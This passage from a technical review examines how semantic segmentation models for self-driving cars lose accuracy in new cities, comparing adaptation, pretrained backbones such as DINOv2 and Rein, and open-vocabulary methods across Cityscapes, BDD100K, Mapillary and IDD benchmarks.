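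On BDD100K, Fan and colleagues started from a Cityscapes-trained network and two others trained on computer-generated images. The adapted model averaged 52.9% across classes, against 51.6% for the Cityscapes network alone. Some individual classes changed much more. Sky rose from 73.5% to 90.2% and building from 63.1% to 71.7%, which suggests that the adapted model confused sky with building less often, an error Yu and colleagues had noticed on American streets. But motorcycle fell from 47.1% to 34.7% and rider from 37.3% to 27.4%, so the model became worse at finding people on motorcycles even though its average rose.

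Fan and colleagues also filmed city streets with a test car from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. Their network trained on BDD100K scored 51.9% on these images, and the adapted model scored 55.8%. They didn't train a network on labelled NIO images, so it is unknown how far the adapted model falls short of one. The gain of 3.9 points is about the same as the 4 points that Chen and colleagues' method gained in Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei in 2017.

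Many adaptation papers report much larger gains, but most of them use computer-generated street scenes as the original training images. Their results mainly measure adaptation from graphics to photographs, which is a different problem from adapting between two real cities.

### A team entering a new city

Suppose a team with a Cityscapes-trained model plans to start driving in Jakarta. Before it has any images of the city, it can retrain the model on Vistas and other public datasets, after matching their class lists. This costs no labelling, and the results in India suggest that it could recover around half of the gap. (Starting from a network with large-scale pretraining is another option that needs nothing from Jakarta.)

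A few days of filming would then provide thousands of unlabelled images. The team could use them for adaptation, or to generate training images that look like Jakarta, as Qian and colleagues did for Boston. The team should label a test set first, because without one it can't tell whether adaptation has helped or has made the model worse at recognising a class such as motorcycle. At the Cityscapes rate of more than an hour and a half per image, labelling 300 test images would take over 450 hours, and labelling a training set as large as IDD's would take more than 10,000.

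If the team does label local training images, it also has to keep the model accurate in the cities it already serves. Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026), in *MILE*, trained a SegFormer-B5 with labels from Germany, the United States and India in several ways (mIoU in %):

| | Cityscapes | BDD100K | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each | 71.8 | 60.3 | 74.1 |
| One network, trained on each in turn | 55.5 | 50.2 | 73.5 |
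| One network, trained on all together | 66.4 | 56.2 | 71.3 |
| One network with a small add-on for each | 71.2 | 58.4 | 71.1 |

Continuing to train the German model on American and then Indian images lowered its score in Germany by 16 points. Training on all three together avoided most of that loss, but the combined network still scored lower in all three places than networks trained separately for each. Muralidhara and colleagues suspect that the three places differ too much for one network. In the *MSeg* experiments, however, the combined network came within 3 points of the locally trained one on IDD and within 1.3 on Cityscapes, and it scored slightly higher on BDD100K.

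Each region's add-on is a correction to the original weights, which stay fixed. If a layer has a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, the correction is the product of a 1,000 by 16 grid and a 16 by 1,000 grid, so training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The system compares each new image's features with the average for each region and uses the closest region's add-on. An add-on can also have its own class list, so the Indian one can label auto-rickshaws. The Indian add-on scored 64.9% on IDD's full list of 26 classes when the system was given the region in advance, less than a point below a separate network.

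## Models with large-scale pretraining

Most of the networks described so far began as classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects. Many newer ones begin with a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, that was trained on a far larger and more varied collection. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, calls this a paradigm change. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 37.9% on BDD100K in 2018, and by October 2026 one had reached 67.6%, though only part of that rise comes from the larger collections.

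### What pretraining can and can't supply

The backbones differ in how they are pretrained. DINOv2 is trained without labels to produce similar features for different crops of the same photograph. CLIP is trained to match photographs with their captions. EVA-02 combines CLIP's features with a second training task, filling in hidden parts of an image.

After pretraining, researchers attach a decoder and train it on the 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images. The decoder learns which features indicate a bus from German buses alone. If the backbone was pretrained on images of buses from many countries, its features for a Lagos minibus may be close to its features for a German bus, and the decoder will then label the minibus correctly without having trained on one. The same could happen with an American road sign. An ImageNet backbone was pretrained on fewer kinds of bus, so its features for the two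 vehicles are more likely to differ.

The decoder can't learn from pretraining how Cityscapes, or a dataset from another city, separates two classes. Cityscapes labels most vans as cars, so a decoder trained on it may keep labelling minibuses as cars even if the backbone separates the two perfectly. The same problem arises with IDD, which labels the road separately from the drivable ground beside it.

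Research on domain generalization mostly does not address how the same class can differ between cities. *Learning Content-enhanced Mask Transformer for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Bi, You and Gevers, 2024) assumes that classes stay largely the same from one city to the next while the "style", meaning landscape, weather and light, changes. This assumption is reasonable for sky and road but doubtful for buses.

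### Fine-tuning, freezing and Rein

A team can fine-tune the whole backbone on Cityscapes or freeze it and train only the decoder. Full fine-tuning fits German streets better but may overwrite some of what the backbone learned during pretraining. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a compromise called Rein, which freezes the backbone and adds a small trainable correction after each layer.

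The correction works like a lookup table. Each layer has 100 learned tokens, which are lists of c numbers, the same length as the features of one image patch. If f holds the features of all the patches and T holds the tokens, Rein first measures how well each patch matches each token:

S = softmax(f Tᵀ / √c)

The softmax turns the matches for a patch into weights that add up to 1. A small shared layer turns each token into a correction, and each patch receives the weighted sum of these corrections. Another small layer adjusts this sum, and Rein adds the result to f before the next layer of the backbone.

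Because the weights add up to 1, every patch would get a full correction even if its features were already right. Rein therefore discards the first token's correction. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 for a patch, only a tenth of the usual correction remains.

To save memory, Rein builds each matrix of tokens from two thin matrices, much as Muralidhara and colleagues did in their regional add-ons. It trains about 3 million parameters, compared with 304 million for full fine-tuning.

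*Rein++* (2025) compares the three approaches on several backbones, using a slightly improved Rein. All the models trained on Cityscapes (mIoU in %, BDD100K / Mapillary):

| Backbone | Full fine-tuning | Frozen | Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Large | 52.7 / 71.5 | 52.8 / 65.3 | 57.2 / 71.2 |
| EVA-02, Large | 62.4 / 75.3 | 55.3 / 69.5 | 60.8 / 73.8 |
| DINOv2, Large | 61.3 / 76.0 | 63.5 / 75.4 | 65.0 / 76.0 |
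| Radio, Giant | 64.4 / 76.3 | 54.7 / 71.4 | 66.0 / 76.9 |

(Radio learned by imitating several other pretrained models.)

Wei and colleagues argue that training fewer parameters keeps a model from overfitting to its source data. The DINOv2 results on BDD100K support this, since even the frozen backbone beats full fine-tuning. With EVA-02, however, full fine-tuning beats Rein on both datasets, which counts against the argument. The best approach seems to depend on how well the pretrained features already suit segmentation.

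The choice of backbone matters more than the choice between these methods. With Rein, CLIP scored 8 points lower than DINOv2 on BDD100K. CLIP's pretraining matches whole photographs with captions, which may do little to teach it exactly where an object ends. A bigger network isn't necessarily better. InternVL-C, with 6 billion weights, scored 63.8% on BDD100K with Rein, slightly below the DINOv2 model with 0.3 billion.

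### Cityscapes-trained models from 2022 to 2026

SIFR has the highest scores in the table below. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues describe it in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). The scores for SAW (2022), an older method for ResNet networks, and for VLTSeg (2024) and MFuser (2025), which use vision-language pretraining, also come from their paper. DPMFormer, from *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), adapts its text descriptions of the classes to each image. Bi and colleagues built CMFormer on Mask2Former, the standard decoder.

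| Year | Model | Pretraining | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SAW, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| 2023 | Mask2Former, Swin-L | ImageNet | 60.1 | 72.2 |
| 2024 | CMFormer, Swin-L | ImageNet | 62.6 | 73.6 |
| 2023 | Rein, first version | DINOv2 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| 2024 | VLTSeg | Vision-language | 64.4 | 76.4 |
| 2025 | DPMFormer | Vision-language | 64.2 | 76.7 |
| 2025 | *Rein++*, best average | Radio | 66.0 | 76.9 |
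| 2025 | MFuser | Vision-language and vision-only | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| 2026 | SIFR | CLIP and DINOv2 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

Much of the improvement came before large-scale pretraining. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L, a large transformer also pretrained on ImageNet, added 7 points on BDD100K and 12 on Mapillary. CMFormer added 1 to 3 points by combining the image features with a lower-resolution copy, which changes less with lighting and style. SIFR scores another 5 points higher on both datasets. SIFR's lead looks larger in Bai and colleagues' own comparison because they list a version of CMFormer with a smaller backbone, which scored 59.3% on BDD100K and 71.1% on Mapillary.

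SIFR's backbones also account for most of its score. The method keeps CLIP and DINOv2 frozen, merges their features, and splits the result into slow variations across the image, such as overall brightness, and fast ones, such as edges. It then rescales the decoder's features D by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the slow variations alone:

D′ = (D − μ_low) / (σ_low + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The rescaling is meant to remove differences in light and haze while leaving edges intact. Without the rescaling and the special merging, the same backbones scored 65.6% on BDD100K and 76.2% on Mapillary, so the two additions contributed only about 2 points.

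Scores for the same method vary between papers, so a difference of a point or two is not good evidence of progress. Wei and colleagues report 65.0% and 72.3% for Rein, Bai and colleagues list it at 63.5% and 74.0%, and *Rein++* lists it at 63.1% and 76.0%. Even the frozen DINOv2 backbone, with no method added, went from 69.7% on Mapillary in the 2023 paper to 75.4% in *Rein++*, so something in the training or scoring must have changed. By the 2023 figures, Rein did slightly worse on Mapillary than CMFormer did with ImageNet pretraining.

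DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, may raise these scores further. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports 81.1% on Cityscapes for DINOv3 and 75.6% for a large DINOv2. A much smaller DINOv3 scored 79.5%, so the newer pretraining seems to matter more than model size. However, these models were both trained for segmentation and tested on Cityscapes, and de Jorge and colleagues' tests of other networks show that such scores are a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere.

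Many of the best-known results in this field come from models trained on images from computer games, so they don't measure location shift. SIFR scores 62.5% on BDD100K and 72.0% on Mapillary after training on images from the game GTA V. These scores are 5 to 6.5 points lower than after training on Cityscapes. Wei and colleagues' headline score of 78.4% on Cityscapes also comes from training on computer-generated images.

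One table in Wei and colleagues' paper almost certainly has the wrong caption and does not test location shift. The caption describes a transfer from Cityscapes to BDD100K, which would mean that Rein reached an IoU of 81.6% on American buses after training on German images. But the average in the same row, 66.4%, is Rein's score on Cityscapes after training on GTA V, and the accompanying text also describes that test, so the bus score is for German buses.

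### How much of the loss remains

Calculating the raw drop requires a home score, and Wei and colleagues report a close substitute. A Rein model with a DINOv2 backbone scored 82.5% on Cityscapes after training on computer-generated images and a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, about 186 images. A model trained on all of Cityscapes would probably do at least as well. The drop from 82.5% is about 17 points on BDD100K and 6 to 10 points on Mapillary, depending on which paper's score for Rein is right. The drop on BDD100K was 33.5 points in Yu and colleagues' 2018 experiment.

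BDD100K is hard even for models trained on it, so the gap to the ceiling should be much smaller than 17 points. The 62.6% from the best network in *Backbone Matters* and the 67.1% from the network that Kim and colleagues trained on four datasets can serve as rough ceilings.

| Trained on Cityscapes | BDD100K score | Gap to 62.6% | Gap to 67.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMFormer | 62.6 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Rein, DINOv2 | 65.0 | −2.4 | 2.1 |
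| *Rein++*, Radio | 66.0 | −3.4 | 1.1 |
| SIFR | 67.6 | −5.0 | −0.5 |

A negative gap means that the model trained on German streets did better on American streets than the older network trained on them. A company choosing a model can therefore use a modern backbone with German labels in place of an older network with American labels.

This doesn't show that location has stopped mattering. A true ceiling for BDD100K would come from the same backbone trained on that dataset's own labels, but Bai and colleagues trained SIFR only on GTA V or Cityscapes. SIFR would presumably score higher with BDD100K's labels, if only because it would learn that dataset's labelling rules. Wei and colleagues' results on Cityscapes suggest how large the gain might be. Their DINOv2 model scored 78.4% before training on the 186 Cityscapes images and 4 points more afterwards, though part of that gain must come from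 seeing real photographs for the first time.

*Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* notes that these tests also mix differences in location with differences in weather and time of day. Mapillary's average includes many European images, so a model could score well overall but poorly on images from Africa.

India would be a harder test, but the experiments by Bi, Wei and Bai and their colleagues don't include IDD. The closest available results are for SegFormer-B5, which was pretrained on ImageNet. In de Jorge and colleagues' study, it scored 62.5% on IDD after training on Cityscapes, and in Muralidhara and colleagues' study, it scored 74.1% after training on IDD. The gap is about 12 points, although the two studies may have scored different classes. If large-scale pretraining added 5 points in India, as it seems to on BDD100K, more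 than half of that gap would remain.

Bad weather now seems to reduce accuracy less than a new country does, at least for one model. Wei and colleagues' Cityscapes-trained Rein scored 77.6% on ACDC, above the 70.0% that DeepLabv3+ reached after training on ACDC itself. Rein's score was about 5 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes, and about 17 points lower on BDD100K. De Jorge and colleagues had found larger drops in bad weather than in India for most of their networks. How much this has changed is uncertain, because Bai and colleagues list Rein at 55.9% at night while Wei and colleagues report 70.6%, possibly because one paper used the validation images and the other the test images.

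### Naming classes in words

All the models in these tables choose from the 19 Cityscapes classes, so none can label an auto-rickshaw correctly. Open-vocabulary segmentation removes this limit by letting the user supply the class names as text. A model such as CLIP turns each name into a list of numbers and each patch of the image into another list of the same length. The more similar the two lists, the better the patch fits the name.

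*Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhao, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests such models on new classes and new datasets together. The models train on Cityscapes images labelled with only seven classes: road, sidewalk, building, vegetation, sky, person and car. One group of tests uses the usual 19 classes on ACDC, BDD100K and Mapillary. Another uses 58 classes in total, including tunnels, traffic cones, construction workers and animals.

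S²-Corr is designed to handle the noisy matches between image patches and class names that occur in unfamiliar scenes. At night, for example, patches all over the image may partly match "sky". Older methods clean up the matches by comparing many patches with one another, but this can also spread errors. S²-Corr instead goes through the patches in order and carries forward a running summary in which the influence of earlier patches fades with distance. If each step keeps 80% of the summary, a patch ten steps back has only 11% of its original influence, so a distant error has little effect.

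| mIoU (%) | Training labels | 19-class tests | 58-class tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxyCLIP | None | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| CAT-Seg | 171 classes, everyday photographs | 32.8 | 33.1 |
| CAT-Seg | 7 classes, Cityscapes | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| S²-Corr | 7 classes, Cityscapes | 55.8 | 53.2 |

CAT-Seg scored over 16 points higher after training on a few thousand Cityscapes street images labeled with seven classes than after training on everyday photographs labeled with 17 of the 19 test classes. Learning to associate the word "bus" with buses is evidently not enough for a model to outline them well in traffic.

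The averages don't show how well S²-Corr does on classes it never trained on. Zhao and colleagues publish scores for each class, but that table can't be relied on, because some of the IoUs it lists for competing methods are above 100%, which is impossible. As a rough estimate, if the seven classes S²-Corr trained on averaged 85% in the 19-class tests, the other 12 would have averaged about 39%.

Giving a model the name of a class replaces part of what labelled examples teach, but a good deal is still missing. Zhao and colleagues trained S²-Corr on GTA V images with labels for seven classes, and then with labels for all 19. The extra labels raised the score by 13 points on Cityscapes, 11.5 on BDD100K and 14 on Mapillary. The training images come from a game, so the scores don't measure the effect of location, but the comparison isolates the effect of the labels because the images stayed the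 same.

The 58-class average of 53.2% probably makes unfamiliar objects seem easier to segment than they are. Two of its four test sets are ACDC and BDD100K images to which an image generator added objects such as zebras, umbrellas and drones. S²-Corr scored about 62% on both, but only 53% to 54% on the ordinary 19-class versions of the same datasets, so the added objects must be easier to segment than real walls, poles and traffic signs. On the two sets without added objects, it scored 47.4% (worldwide Mapillary images with 30 classes) and 41.9% (American-style road works with 10 classes).

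Open-vocabulary models can also flag unexpected objects. Zhao and colleagues gave S²-Corr the 19 Cityscapes class names and 150 names of other things, and counted any pixel labeled with one of the extra names as an unknown object. This method outlined unusual objects with an IoU of 82.9% on one test set, but only 36.3% on another showing lost items on the road. It gives a car more information than the low confidence that de Jorge and colleagues measured, because it also provides a guess at what the object is.

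None of the 58 classes is a vehicle specific to one region, such as an auto-rickshaw or a Tempo Traveller, so the benchmark doesn't test whether typing the name of such a vehicle would be enough to segment it in India. Familiar class names could also cause disagreements, because a model that learned "bus" from captions has learned how people around the world use the word, and that usage may not match the Cityscapes rule or a local one. This could be an advantage for minibuses, since many captions probably call them buses.

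### Are the test places still unseen?

Bai and colleagues treat BDD100K and Mapillary as unseen because SIFR's training on street scenes used no images from either. But the backbones had already been pretrained on huge collections. DINOv2's has about 142 million images, so it could easily include streets in New York or São Paulo. It might even include some of the test photographs, since both datasets are several years older than DINOv2 and Mapillary's images come from a public photo-sharing service.

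How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. They are fair for a company that wants to drive in São Paulo, because it can use the same backbone and benefit from whatever the backbone learned there, provided that the streets where the car will drive are about as well photographed as the ones in the test. In a town with few public photographs, the model could do noticeably worse than it does on Mapillary.

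The scores are harder to defend as a measurement of location shift. If a model's backbone has trained on unlabelled images of the target, the model is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalization. Pretraining on a test photograph doesn't give the backbone its segmentation labels, but the effect could still be large. Adding images from more places, without human labels, raised the score of Piva and colleagues' network by 14 points on average.

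CMFormer, which was pretrained on ImageNet, came within 5 points of SIFR. ImageNet probably contains few images of the target streets, since Wei and colleagues contrast it with urban scenes. If earlier exposure to the test places explained the whole difference between the models, it would add about 5 points. This is only a rough limit, because the models also differ in other ways and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

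A cleaner test of whether familiarity with particular places matters would use photographs taken after a backbone's pretraining had ended, some of streets that appear often in public photographs and some of streets that hardly appear at all. If the model did equally well on both, familiarity would matter little. A more expensive experiment would pretrain the same backbone twice, once on the full collection and once without any images from India. Both versions would then be trained on Cityscapes and tested on IDD. The difference between their scores would show how much a model gains from pretraining on images of a country without segmentation labels.
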